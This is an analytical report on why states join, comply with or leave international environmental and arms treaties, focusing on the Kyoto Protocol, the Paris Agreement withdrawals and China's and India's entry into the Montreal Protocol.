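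Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese ambassador who had presided over the failed conference, spoke for his country at the review of the ban. He asked the parties to seek new members through regional talks, publicize the effects of nuclear weapons, and work more closely with scientists and survivors. Vietnam News Agency reported that the parties broadly agreed that the treaty needed more members, a way to verify disarmament, and more help for victims. They also raised concerns about the modernization of arsenals and the growing role of deterrence.

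The conference was due to end on 4 December with a document setting priorities for the next five years. Its participants had a much easier task than delegates to the NPT conference, who had to find wording that the United States, Russia, China and Iran could all accept. The parties to the ban already agree that nuclear weapons should be illegal, so a strong final text would be weak evidence that any nuclear-armed government had moved closer to their view.

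## The Kyoto Protocol without the United States

Unlike the parties to the nuclear ban, which had no warheads to give up, the members of the Kyoto Protocol burned large quantities of coal, oil and gas. Most Kyoto members also report their emissions every year, so researchers can estimate in tonnes what the treaty achieved after the United States rejected it in 2001. The members as a group easily met their targets for 2008 to 2012, but about three quarters of the reduction had happened before governments finished writing the treaty.

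### Targets and tradable allowances

The industrialized countries' emission targets ranged from 8 per cent below 1990 levels to 10 per cent above them. Governments had agreed in Berlin in 1995, before the Kyoto talks began, that developing countries would take on no new commitments.

The treaty text, published by the United Nations, turns each target into a fixed number of allowances for the five years from 2008 to 2012:

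allowances = target (as a share of 1990 emissions) × 1990 emissions × 5

A country that emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and had a target of 92 per cent of that level received 460 million allowances for the five years, each covering one tonne. If it emitted 480 million tonnes in that time, it had to obtain another 20 million allowances. If it emitted 430 million, it could sell the 30 million left over or save them for a later period.

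A country that was short of allowances had several options:

- buy allowances from another country with a target
- pay for a project that cut emissions in another country with a target, and take over some of that country's allowances as credits
- pay for a project in a developing country through the Clean Development Mechanism, and receive new credits
- pool its target with others, as 15 members of the European Union did

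Only the Clean Development Mechanism increased the total amount that industrialized countries could emit. This did no harm to the climate if the project that earned the credits would not have gone ahead without the payment from selling them. If the project would have happened anyway, the credits let the buyer emit more without a matching cut elsewhere.

The United States had pressed hard for emissions trading, which many European governments distrusted. *Ex-post evaluation of the Kyoto Protocol* (Morel and Shishlov, 2014) reports that negotiators in 1997 knew former communist countries would have large surpluses of emission allowances and expected the United States to buy many of them. When the United States left, the surpluses remained without their main expected buyer.

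### The Senate vote and Russia's veto

Five months before the Kyoto conference, the U.S. Senate passed *S. Res. 98* (1997), which opposed joining any agreement that limited industrialized countries' emissions unless it also set limits for developing countries in the same period. The resolution also opposed joining any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. The NZ Herald reported that the vote was 95 to 0.

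The resolution was not legally binding, but ratification needs the support of two thirds of the Senate. The exemption agreed in Berlin ensured that the Kyoto treaty would fail the first condition. President Bill Clinton's administration signed it anyway but never submitted it to the Senate. President George W. Bush repeated the Senate's two objections in the White House's *Text of a Letter from the President* (2001), dated 13 March.

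President George W. Bush's decision to reject the protocol gave Russia a veto. Douma and Ratsiborinskaya's *The Russian Federation and the Kyoto Protocol* puts the United States' share of industrialized countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions at 36.1 per cent and Russia's at 17.4 per cent. Without the United States, the remaining countries accounted for 63.9 per cent. Without Russia as well, they accounted for only 46.5 per cent, short of the 55 per cent the protocol needed to take effect.

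Russia used this position to get better terms. In 2001 the parties let countries count some of the carbon absorbed by their managed forests towards their targets, up to a limit for each country. Between a meeting in Bonn in July and another in Marrakesh in November, Russia got its limit raised from about 17.6 million to 33 million tonnes of carbon a year. Japan and Canada, whose ratifications had also become more valuable, won generous limits too.

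The European Union ratified the protocol in May 2002 and then spent more than two years trying to persuade Russia to do the same. Russia's prime minister promised ratification "in the very near future" that September, but a year later President Vladimir Putin still would not give a date. His economic adviser, Andrei Illarionov, said the protocol would doom Russia to poverty and later compared it to Auschwitz.

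Douma and Ratsiborinskaya think this hostility was probably a bargaining tactic. Russia wanted the European Union's support for its entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO). At a summit on 21 May 2004, Putin said that the Union had made concessions in the trade talks and that Russia would therefore move faster on Kyoto. The lower house of parliament approved ratification that October by 334 votes to 73.

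Europe conceded a good deal to get Russia to join, though Russia's target required no effort. The target was to keep emissions at or below 1990 levels, and in 1999 they were 38 per cent below. But Russia's membership brought the treaty into force for countries whose targets did require some effort.

Kyoto's entry-into-force rule protected members from being bound while most of their industrial competitors stayed out. But once one large emitter had left, the rule also let another demand concessions for staying. The weapons bans avoided this problem because they needed only a certain number of ratifications, from any states.

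### Compliance from 2008 to 2012

*Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) analyses the final emissions and trading data for the 36 countries that took part fully. Only nine emitted more than their targets allowed: Austria, Denmark, Iceland, Japan, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, Norway, Spain and Switzerland. Their combined excess was about 1 per cent of the emissions the treaty capped, and they covered it with allowances and credits. The paper concludes that all 36 countries complied.

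Carbon Pulse's *Ukraine in non-compliance with Kyoto Protocol* reports one exception, based on UN data. Ukraine's emissions were far below its target, so its breach probably concerned how it accounted for its allowances.

Together, the 36 countries emitted 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than their targets allowed. Most of that margin came from the collapse of communist economies after 1990, when factories closed and energy use fell. By 1997 the former communist countries emitted about 2.2 billion tonnes a year less than in their base years, but the treaty still based their allowances on the old levels, which created a surplus that critics call "hot air".

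The table shows the margin recalculated from Shishlov and colleagues' figures for three other conditions. The last row is based on the assumption that their effects add up.

| Case | Margin below the targets, in billion tonnes a year |
|---|---|
| As recorded | 2.4 |
| Without the post-communist surplus | 0.2 |
| Without the special rules for forests and land use | 2.0 |
| With the United States and Canada taking part | 1.4 |
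| All three changes together | −1.2 |

American membership alone would not have made the treaty demanding. The United States could have bought surplus allowances from Russia and Ukraine, and the members' total emissions would still have been under their combined limit. The treaty would have required a substantial further cut only if it had included the United States and set stricter targets for the former communist countries.

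The recession, which negotiators in 1997 could not have predicted, made compliance even easier, because a fixed limit is easier to meet when the economy shrinks. Morel and Shishlov calculate that emissions from developed countries, including the United States, fell by 1.5 billion tonnes a year between 2007 and 2009.

Among the large countries, Japan depended most on purchased allowances and credits. By the end of 2013 it had bought 226 million allowances and held 172 million project credits. Under some of these deals, the Czech Republic, Ukraine and Estonia promised to spend the money on cutting their own emissions, which gave Japan's purchases some environmental value even where the allowances were surplus.

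The Clean Development Mechanism sent money to countries that had no targets, which gave the protocol a way to influence them that the weapons bans lacked. By January 2014 its projects had earned about 1.4 billion credits, more than 90 per cent of them in China, India, South Korea, Brazil and Mexico. About 55 per cent of the credits came from destroying two industrial gases. One of them, HFC-23, is a by-product of making a refrigerant, and the credits for destroying it were worth so much more than the cost of doing so that some factories had a reason to produce more of it. The European Union stopped accepting these credits in 2013.

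The Western members, including Japan, would have met their combined target without any surplus from the post-communist countries. Direct emissions from their industry fell by about 21 per cent between 1990 and 2010, although industrial output rose by 3 per cent. But emissions per unit of output fell by 23 per cent in these countries and by 21 per cent in the United States and Canada, which suggests most of this improvement would have happened without the treaty.

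The larger difference was in energy supply. Western members moved to fuels that emit less carbon, mainly from oil to gas, while the United States and Canada changed their mix very little. Some of that switch had begun before 1997 for cost reasons, so even this comparison does not isolate Kyoto's effect.

### Estimates of what Kyoto changed

To measure Kyoto's effect, researchers have to estimate what members would have emitted without it. The selection problem that von Stein found in the IMF data arises here too, because governments that already intended to cut emissions may have been more willing to accept a target.

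Aichele and Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations*, dealt with this by using participation in the International Criminal Court as an instrument, a factor that helps to predict which countries accept targets but should not itself affect emissions. The idea is that governments that favour international agreements tend to join both the court and the Kyoto Protocol, and that a war crimes court has no direct influence on how much coal a country burns. Their data, described in *Carbon Footprints*, cover 40 countries from 1995 to 2007.

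The 2011 manuscript *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* estimates that Kyoto reduced members' domestic emissions by about 7 per cent. The data stop before the targets took effect in 2008, so the estimate measures only what countries did to prepare for the limits. The data also leave out most of the recession, whose effect on emissions would be hard to separate from the treaty's.

Other estimates vary more. Felbermayr (2018) presented results for 133 countries and concluded that Kyoto had affected outcomes despite its weak enforcement. In 2013, he and Aichele had estimated the reduction at about 10 per cent using a panel of that size, but the result was only marginally statistically significant.

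Nada Maamoun, in *The Kyoto Protocol: Empirical Evidence of a Hidden Success* (2019), also arrived at about 7 per cent. She used a form of synthetic control, which estimates a country's path without a policy from the records of countries that did not have it. Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler also used synthetic control in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies* (2017), but they looked at large emitters one at a time and found little evidence that Kyoto had reduced their emissions.

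These results conflict less than they seem to. Maamoun estimated an average effect across all members, and a 7 per cent effect can be clear in that average but too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in any one country. An average can also give Luxembourg the same weight as Germany, in which case it would overstate the effect on total emissions if small countries responded more.

The court's early members included nearly all of Europe, so Aichele and Felbermayr's instrument may partly reflect other European policies that became stricter in the same years, such as high fuel taxes. Any comparison with countries outside the treaty is also flawed because the treaty may have raised emissions there. If members cut emissions by 5 per cent and outsiders' emissions rose by 2 per cent as a result, the gap would be about 7 percentage points, and a researcher could mistake all of it for a cut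 by members.

The evidence suggests that the protocol modestly reduced members' domestic emissions, probably by less than 10 per cent. That is more than critics usually credit it with, but far less than the 24 per cent fall in members' recorded emissions.

### Leakage

Leakage is the movement of a restricted activity from members of a treaty to countries outside it. For emissions, economists usually express it as a rate:

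leakage = increase in outsiders' emissions caused by the policy ÷ cut in members' emissions

If members cut 100 tonnes and outsiders emit 15 tonnes more as a result, leakage is 15 per cent and the net cut is 85 tonnes. If leakage exceeds 100 per cent, the policy raises world emissions.

Leakage happens in two main ways. A steel company may move production to a country without a limit or lose customers to competitors there. Members that burn less oil and coal also lower the world price of both, so other countries burn more. Cleaner technology can instead reduce emissions outside the treaty, if other countries adopt machines that members developed to meet their targets.

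Economic models have mostly given moderate leakage rates. In 2007, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reported estimates of 5 to 20 per cent for Kyoto. In a 2014 review of later modelling studies of climate policy, Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion found a range of 5 to 25 per cent, with a mean of 14 per cent.

Aichele and Felbermayr's results imply much more. A country's carbon footprint counts the carbon dioxide released to make what its people consume and invest in, wherever it is made. They found that Kyoto had lowered members' domestic emissions but not their footprints. Taken literally, this means that imports cancelled out the whole domestic cut. In a working-paper version of *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations*, they also estimated that Kyoto had raised imported emissions by 17 percentage points relative to domestic ones.

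General trends in trade fit that account. When the treaty took effect in 2005, rich countries' consumption was already causing more emissions than they produced at home. Global Issues' *Following the Carbon Footprint to the 'Emissions Reduction' Fallacy* (2011) reports that consumption-based emissions in the 30 most industrialized countries were about 16 per cent higher that year than production-based ones. Morel and Shishlov found that the Western members' consumption-based emissions rose by 5.9 per cent between 1990 and 2011.

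But leakage of close to 100 per cent is hard to believe. China joined the WTO in December 2001, only months before most members ratified Kyoto, and its exports then grew rapidly for reasons unrelated to climate policy. The statistical method removes this influence only if it affected countries with and without targets about equally. Few companies had much reason to move, since European factories received most of their allowances free. Failing to detect a fall in footprints also doesn't show that they stayed the same.

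In *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (2024), Jonathan Colmer and colleagues compared French manufacturers that had to hold carbon allowances with similar firms that did not. They found that the regulated firms cut emissions by 14 to 16 per cent without producing less or detectably moving emissions to suppliers elsewhere. They could not measure the effect on world fuel prices. On balance, leakage probably cancelled a noticeable fraction of Kyoto's benefit, but not all of it.

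### Canada's exit and the second period

Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below 1990 levels but let them rise well above that. It announced in December 2011 that it would withdraw and left a year later, before anyone could find it in breach. The environment minister, Peter Kent, argued that a treaty that did not limit emissions from the United States and China could not work. Most of Canada's exports went to the United States, so Canadian companies were competing with firms in a country that had no Kyoto target.

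Kent said that staying would cost Canada 14 billion dollars. Morel and Shishlov calculate that Canada was short of 728 million allowances and could have bought credits in 2014 for about 10 cents each, or 70 to 80 million dollars. This comparison is a little unfair to the government, because credits still cost several dollars each when it decided to leave. But even at 5 dollars each, Canada could have complied for about 3.6 billion, much less than it claimed.

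Kyoto penalised a country that missed its target by making it cover the shortfall in the next period, plus an extra 30 per cent, and by taking away its right to sell allowances. But this penalty mattered only to countries that accepted a target for the next period, and no country had to accept one. As Downs and colleagues would expect, enforcement failed with the first large member that would have faced the penalty.

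Few large emitters joined the second period, from 2013 to 2020. Japan, Russia and New Zealand remained parties but took no new targets, and the countries that did take them, led by the European Union, produced less than 15 per cent of the world's emissions. The amendment that made the new targets binding entered into force on 31 December 2020, the day the period ended.

The surplus also shaped this second round. The 36 countries had more than 13 billion allowances left over, 5.8 billion of them Russian, according to Carbon Pulse. At a conference in Doha in 2012, the parties kept countries from using most of the surplus to emit more than they had on average from 2008 to 2010. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan then threatened to withdraw, according to Carbon Market Watch's *Bursting Kyoto's Hot Air Bubble (COP18 analysis)*. Ukraine, the only one of the three with a binding limit in the first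 period, had been a willing member while that limit was far above its emissions, but it objected once a new limit might constrain it.

### Europe's carbon market and border charge

The European Union's carbon market, the Emissions Trading System, has lasted longer than Kyoto's targets. Emissions trading was an American idea, but the European Commission proposed the system in October 2001, seven months after Bush rejected the protocol. It opened in January 2005. Power stations and large factories must hold an allowance for each tonne they emit, and the total number of allowances falls over time.

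In its early years the market had too many allowances, and the price fell below 5 euros a tonne in 2013. Even so, Patrick Bayer and Michaël Aklin estimated in 2020 that the market had cut emissions by about 1.2 billion tonnes between 2008 and 2016, or 3.8 per cent of the Union's emissions in that period. The Union later removed part of the surplus, and the price briefly passed 100 euros in 2023. By 2024 the power stations and factories in the market emitted about half as much as in 2005, partly because wind and solar power had become cheap.

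Kyoto was partly responsible for Europe's carbon market, since the market helped Europe meet its Kyoto target and early trading used Kyoto credits. But European governments passed the law creating the market in 2003, before they knew whether Kyoto would take effect. A group willing to act without the United States might have built something similar without a treaty.

A higher carbon price also made leakage a bigger worry. On 1 January 2026 the Union began applying a border charge, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, to imports of steel, aluminium, cement, fertilizer, hydrogen and electricity. Importers pay for the emissions from making these goods at a price tied to the European market, less any carbon price already paid abroad. If making a tonne of steel releases two tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the producer has paid 20 euros per tonne of carbon dioxide at home when the European price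 is 75 euros, the full charge would be 2 × (75 − 20) = 110 euros.

Importers will pay much less than this at first. The charge rises in stages until 2034, as European producers lose their free allowances, and importers cannot buy the certificates they need until 2027. Unlike Montreal's trade rules, the charge applies to goods from any country with too low a carbon price, whichever treaties that country has joined.

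It is too early to measure how the European Union's carbon charge on imports has affected emissions, but some governments have already responded to it. In 2025 China extended its own carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium, and Türkiye passed a law to create one. A domestic carbon price lets a government collect money that would otherwise go to the Union, so the charge probably encouraged both decisions, although China had planned for years to expand its market. The United States asked for concessions instead, and in a joint trade statement in August 2025 the Union promised to work on applying the charge more flexibly.

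### The Paris Agreement and the American withdrawals

The Paris Agreement of 2015 dropped the features of Kyoto to which the US Senate had objected. Every country, rich or poor, makes a pledge, but it chooses the content and has no legal duty to achieve it. Countries must update and strengthen their pledges every five years. AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026) explains that this design let President Barack Obama join without another Senate vote, under the 1992 climate convention that the Senate had already approved.

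In Barrett's participation model, the Paris Agreement is a wide, shallow treaty, with many members and modest demands. It attracted almost every state, including China and India, and made it much easier for the United States to reverse its position. The modest demands allowed the United States to join but did not make it stay. It joined in 2016, left in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again on 27 January 2026, a date given in EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026).

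President Donald Trump also ordered the United States out of the 1992 convention, along with dozens of other international bodies, on 7 January 2026. The convention requires no emission cuts, but its parties use it to negotiate and to report their emissions. The United States had already failed to submit its most recent annual emissions inventory, according to Freedman, Nilsen and Waldenberg (2026), in *Trump moves to pull US out of bedrock global climate treaty*. Lawyers disagree about whether a president can withdraw from a Senate-approved treaty without Congress's consent. If the withdrawal stands, it will take effect in 2027, and the United States will be the first country to leave the convention.

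By November 2026, no other government had followed the United States out of the global climate talks. Gelles and Friedman (2026), in *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks*, counted 197 nations at that month's climate summit in Antalya, which the US government boycotted for the second year in a row. Some negotiators there were already talking about an American return if a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028.

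The remaining members' pledges have not made up for the American absence. Harlan (2026), in *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress*, reports a United Nations projection that the world will warm by 2.6°C this century if other countries keep their pledges, 0.3°C more than a comparable estimate a year earlier. According to the UN report, emissions growth slowed across the G20 in 2025, with the United States as the main exception. Countries inside the agreement therefore did not abandon their own policies in response, but those policies had little visible influence on the U.S. government.

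## Why China and India joined the Montreal Protocol late

The members of the Montreal Protocol persuaded their two largest holdouts, China and India, to join. Both refused in 1987 but were members by the middle of 1992, less than four years after the treaty took effect. The countries that stayed in the Paris Agreement have not persuaded the United States to return, and no comparable holdout has joined any of the three weapons bans.

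### The objections of 1987 to 1989

China and India argued that richer countries had caused the damage and should pay to repair it. Developed countries had less than a quarter of the world's population at the time but used 88 per cent of its CFCs (Pfluger 2010, *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*). Those figures imply that average use per person was more than 20 times higher in developed countries than in developing ones. China and India had over a third of the world's people but used only about 3 per cent of its CFCs.

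Both governments expected their use of CFCs to grow. Chinese factories made fewer than 50,000 refrigerators in 1980 and more than 4 million in 1990, according to official statistics. By 1989 China had twelve factories making CFCs and India had four. A spokesman for China's environment agency acknowledged that ozone loss would hurt the Chinese more than anyone because there were so many of them, but said the demand for modernization was too strong for China to stop making the chemicals.

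Patents were a further worry, especially for India. India made its own CFCs, but foreign companies were developing the substitutes and owned the rights to them, and Indian officials feared becoming dependent on those companies. Some of the first substitutes were also only temporary, so Indian factories might have to convert twice. About two thirds of India's CFC users were small or informal businesses scattered across the country. Many were barely profitable, and the government did not know how to find them all.

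The protocol's rules show why their absence mattered. A developing country could use up to 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person each year before it had to start cutting. China and India had about 1.95 billion people in 1990, so at that level they would have used 585,000 tonnes a year, more than half of the roughly 1.1 million tonnes used worldwide in 1986. Halving developed countries' use, as the 1987 treaty required, would have saved only about 480,000 tonnes a year.

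Pfluger cites a more alarming projection that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil would double the world's 1986 production even if all four followed the protocol. That looks too high, since the protocol's limit of 0.3 kilograms per person would have held the four to under 700,000 tonnes. But they would have had no limit if they had stayed outside the protocol.

### The terms agreed in London

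Article 5 of the 1987 treaty gave developing countries ten more years to make each cut, provided they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year. China and India thought this was inadequate because it delayed the cost of switching to substitutes but didn't help them pay it. At a conference in London in 1989, China's environment commissioner proposed a fund that rich countries would finance in full.

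The parties created the Multilateral Fund when they met in London in June 1990. Its terms are in the new Article 10, published in the United Nations Environment Programme's official record, *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). The fund would pay developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra expense of following the treaty. For a refrigerator maker, this could include the cost of new equipment and of switching to a more expensive coolant. The money had to come on top of existing aid, and donors would share the bill according to the scale used for United Nations dues.

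Donors and recipients each got seven seats on the committee that runs the fund. If the parties could not agree on a question about the fund, they could decide it by a two-thirds vote that included a majority of each group. Neither group could therefore set the fund's terms or increase its budget without support from the other.

The fund's first budget, for 1991 to 1993, was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined. The United States was to provide a quarter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000* (1990). Britain pledged $9 million, or $15 million if other major consumers joined. The extra $80 million came to about 4 cents per person in China and India.

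Even so, the money was controversial. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the 1987 treaty, recounts in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that President George H. W. Bush's administration opposed new contributions until shortly before the London meeting. At that meeting, one large donor insisted that the fund must not become a precedent, and Article 10 states that the fund does not prejudge arrangements for other environmental problems.

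A new Article 10A on technology transfer required each party to take "every practicable step" to transfer the best substitutes to developing countries on fair and favourable terms. This was weaker than India had wanted, because governments did not own the patents. One delegate from a developing country complained that rich countries could ban exports of harmful technology, yet said they could not guarantee transfers of safe technology.

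The parties also changed Article 5 to say that developing countries' ability to make their cuts would depend on the promised money and technology. A country that could not comply because the help had not arrived could notify the other parties, who would suspend the usual procedure for violations while deciding what to do. This let China and India join without relying entirely on the donors to keep their promises.

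Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries outside the treaty. The 1987 text already contained most of these rules, and the London meeting extended them to more chemicals and to exports by all parties. The table covers the chemicals on the original 1987 list.

| Date | What Article 4 required of parties |
|---|---|
| 1 January 1990 | Ban imports of the chemicals from non-parties |
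| 1 January 1992 | Finish a list of products containing them, such as refrigerators, and ban imports of these from non-parties within a year of the list taking effect |
| 1 January 1993 | Ban exports of the chemicals to non-parties |
| 1 January 1994 | Decide whether it was practical to ban imports of goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs |

Parties also had to discourage exports to non-parties of equipment and know-how for making CFCs. Article 4 allowed trade with a non-party if the parties found that the country was following the protocol's rules, so the restrictions were aimed more at a country's conduct than at its failure to join.

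At the end of the London meeting, the Chinese and Indian delegates said they would recommend joining. Maneka Gandhi, India's environment minister, had argued for days over technology before she agreed. Pfluger dates both signatures to the month of the meeting, but the depositary's record shows that China acceded on 14 June 1991 and India on 19 June 1992. Both therefore joined before members had to stop selling the controlled chemicals to non-members.

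### How a trade threat can bring everyone in

Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that the trade rules were the protocol's main incentive to join and comply. An extension of his participation model shows how they could work. In the earlier example, cutting pollution cost a state 10 and gained it 3, so joining had a net cost of 7, and a treaty among 100 equal states stopped growing at four members.

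Suppose now that each trading partner is worth 0.2 to a state, and that members trade only with members and outsiders only with outsiders. If *k* other states are already in the treaty, a state that joins has *k* partners and a state that stays out has 99 − *k*. The benefit from other states' cuts is the same either way, so it drops out:

gain from joining = (0.2*k* − 7) − 0.2(99 − *k*) = 0.4*k* − 26.8

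This is positive only when *k* is more than 67.

| Other states already in | Trade minus net cost, if it joins | Trade, if it stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7.0 | 19.8 | −26.8 |
| 30 | −1.0 | 13.8 | −14.8 |
| 50 | 3.0 | 9.8 | −6.8 |
| 67 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 0 |
| 68 | 6.6 | 6.2 | 0.4 |
| 99 | 12.8 | 0 | 12.8 |

Below the threshold, the trade rule encourages members to leave. In a treaty of 40 states, each member would gain 11.2 by leaving, because most of its possible trading partners are outside. Once membership passes the threshold, the remaining states lose more by staying out as each new member joins, so eventually all of them join. A state that then left would save 7 and lose 19.8. Members would not have to restrict anyone's trade, because no state would be outside the treaty.

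A treaty therefore needs a way past the threshold, and a condition for entry into force can provide one. If members owe nothing and restrict no trade until 69 states have ratified, no state risks joining a treaty that stays too small. The Montreal Protocol's condition served a similar purpose by requiring ratification by states that accounted for at least two thirds of world consumption.

Payments make the threshold easier to reach. If someone covered a new member's entire net cost of 7, that state would gain by joining once 50 others had joined. *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (Barrett 2009) describes the protocol as combining payments from a fund with a trade threat, so that developing countries were no worse off if they joined but worse off if they refused. In Barrett's view, the threat therefore enforced a fair agreement, and it was legitimate because every party had a voice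 in the process that produced it.

The mechanism fails if the trade at stake is too small. With each partner worth 0.05, even a state alone outside the treaty would lose less than 5 in trade while saving 7. Montreal's restrictions covered only the controlled chemicals and products containing them, because the parties' experts later concluded that banning goods made with but not containing CFCs was impractical. The restrictions still covered refrigerators, air conditioners and cars with air conditioning, which a country trying to industrialize might want to export.

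Members also have to be willing to carry out the threat. In the example, each member loses 0.2 by shutting out the last remaining state, so members need a reason to accept that loss. The reason Barrett gives is leakage, meaning that if a non-party could sell CFC refrigerators to members, production would move there and the members' own cuts would achieve less. Members therefore had an interest in keeping those goods out. The protocol also limited consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports, so a member could not meet its target by closing a factory and importing the same chemicals.

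Eichner and Pethig (2015), in *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, are less confident about such threats. They simulated a world with two groups of countries that differ in their demand for fuel and how much environmental damage they suffer. Under some assumptions, a trade embargo held together a global agreement that would otherwise have collapsed, but under others it was unnecessary, had no effect or made cooperation worse.

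The assumption that states are equal matters for Montreal too. Only 60 parties had joined by June 1990, well under half the world's states, but they produced and consumed more than 90 per cent of the chemicals. For a country that wanted to export refrigerators, the treaty was already far past the threshold.

### Trade, money, substitutes and American industry

Barrett writes that members never had to impose the trade restrictions. Strictly speaking, the members' ban on importing the chemicals did take effect in January 1990, while China and India were still outside the protocol, but it probably cost the two countries little because they exported small amounts. So the evidence that the trade threat changed governments' decisions has to come from what they did in anticipation of it.

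Trade explains South Korea's and Taiwan's decisions to follow the protocol much better than money does. South Korea, which exported cars and electrical goods, joined in February 1992, even though it used too much of the ozone-depleting chemicals per person to count on money from the protocol's fund. Taiwan could not join because the United Nations does not recognize it as a state, and it had no prospect of payment. It followed the rules anyway, largely to protect its exports.

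The treaty had included trade restrictions since 1987, but they did not persuade China or India to join in the first three years. Both countries changed their position at the 1990 meeting that created the fund and strengthened the promise of technology transfer. Pfluger concludes that payments were the main reason in both cases, although he thinks India also wanted to avoid trade sanctions. The timing supports him, but it doesn't rule out the trade threat as a reason, because harsher restrictions, due to begin in 1993, were getting closer.

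Comparing Chinese industries gives a better idea of what each incentive did. Refrigerator makers earned a lot from exports and had to stop using CFCs to keep their foreign customers. Foam makers sold mainly within China, where nobody was demanding substitutes, and they switched when the fund paid for it. But the exporters' behaviour is not clear evidence that Article 4's restrictions on imports from non-parties worked. Once rich countries had decided to eliminate CFCs, their shops would have stopped buying CFC refrigerators anyway.

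Domestic politics also made the fund more attractive in China than in India. China's environment agency was weak and short of money, and running projects for the fund would give it staff, training and influence over industry. Chinese scientists were also urging the government to join. In India, the environment ministry expected the work to be costly and unpopular, and environmental scientists preferred to work on local pollution. Some of the public objected to rich countries using the issue to control Indian industry. These differences may help explain why India took a year longer to join, although it got the same terms.

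Some large developing countries, namely Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria, Egypt, Thailand and Malaysia, joined before the London meeting opened, without waiting for the fund. They may have expected one, since the parties had been discussing it for more than a year, but unlike China and India they did not make it a condition of joining. *Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theoretic analysis of the protocol, argues that developing countries could have obtained more because their bargaining position was strong. This is plausible for China and India, since their future emissions could have been large and the fund's first budget was small.

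**Cheap substitutes.** Edward Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) emphasizes the panels of industry experts that reported how quickly users could give up the chemicals. Companies kept finding replacements sooner than expected, so the parties tightened the limits, which gave companies a reason to look for more replacements. At the London meeting, many developed countries reported that they were already ahead of the protocol's timetable.

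Low costs made it easier for every country to agree, but they don't fully explain why China and India joined. If the two countries could have afforded to switch to substitutes without help, they wouldn't have fought so hard over money and patents. More likely, falling costs kept the aid they wanted small enough for donors to pay. Disputes over technology continued after they joined. In the 1990s a foreign supplier reportedly asked an Indian company for $25 million for the process to make HFC-134a, the main replacement for CFCs in refrigerators.

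DuPont and other large chemical companies could develop replacements for CFCs, and the treaty created a market for them. American companies also feared that the US government would restrict CFCs at home while foreign competitors kept selling them, so from 1986 their main association supported international limits. In *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (2000), Elizabeth DeSombre counts such conditions among the reasons the treaty worked and doubts that they can easily be repeated for other treaties.

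The producers' interests help explain why the United States wanted a treaty with trade rules and was prepared to enforce them. They explain much less about China and India, which at first refused to join partly because they feared having to buy substitutes from the same companies.

Statistical studies have looked for these influences across all countries. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, treats ratification as a game in which each government decides in every period whether to join, while the benefits of membership grow over time. One country's ratification can speed up others by making membership more valuable to them, as in the trade model, or slow them down by letting them benefit without joining. Wagner uses Montreal Protocol ratification dates to estimate the direction and size of this effect, then uses simulations to examine its possible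 causes.

This method suits the question better than counting members does, but it has two weaknesses here. Governments may ratify close together because they are imitating one another or reacting to the same scientific news, and these influences are hard to distinguish from trade pressure using ratification dates alone. An estimate for the whole membership is also a poor guide to China and India, which negotiated special terms. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2022) found in *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy* that countries ratified amendments to the protocol faster when they were liberalizing trade. That fits the trade explanation, but governments that open their economies may also be more willing to join treaties in general.

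Money therefore best explains when China and India decided to join. The trade rules discouraged them from refusing the money and building an export industry on CFCs, and cheap substitutes kept costs low. Joining was also easier because both countries were giving up future growth in CFCs. A similar success with nuclear weapons or landmines would require a country to surrender something it already had and thought it needed.

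### Phase-out, spending and the ozone layer

In Copenhagen in November 1992, the parties brought forward the deadline for ending CFC use in developed countries from 2000 to 1 January 1996, as India Environment Portal's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines* reports. Developing countries had to stop the growth of their CFC use in July 1999, halve it by 2005, cut it by 85 per cent by 2007 and end it by 2010, except for a few uses such as asthma inhalers.

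*Who will win the ozone game?* identified the ten-year delay as a source of instability. A developing country could trade openly during the delay while its CFC industry grew, and then refuse to cut. The treaty added to the incentive to expand by basing each country's limit on its average use in 1995 to 1997, so higher use in those years meant a higher limit, up to a cap of 0.3 kilograms per person.

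The danger was real, since China became the world's largest user of ozone-destroying chemicals in the 1990s. But from 1995 to 1997 China used an average of about 58,000 tonnes of CFCs a year and India about 7,000, together roughly a ninth of the 585,000 tonnes that had seemed possible in 1990. Nobody can say how much of the difference was due to the treaty, because better substitutes would have displaced some CFCs anyway.

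Some developing countries were late in meeting the 1999 freeze, according to Down To Earth's *Ozone protection* (1999). China and India ended their ordinary CFC production early, in July 2007 and August 2008 respectively. The main known exception to China's compliance is the illegal production of CFC-11 that scientists detected in the following decade.

The donors were slower at first, and by the Copenhagen meeting many had failed to pay their share, according to UNEP's *Report of the 4th Meeting of the Parties*. A speaker there said developing countries were alarmed. Payments later became more regular. The fund had disbursed $876 million by 1999, and donors had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007. For 2024 to 2026 the parties agreed a budget of $965 million, the largest yet, which brought the total agreed since 1991 to more than $5 billion. China has received more than any other country.

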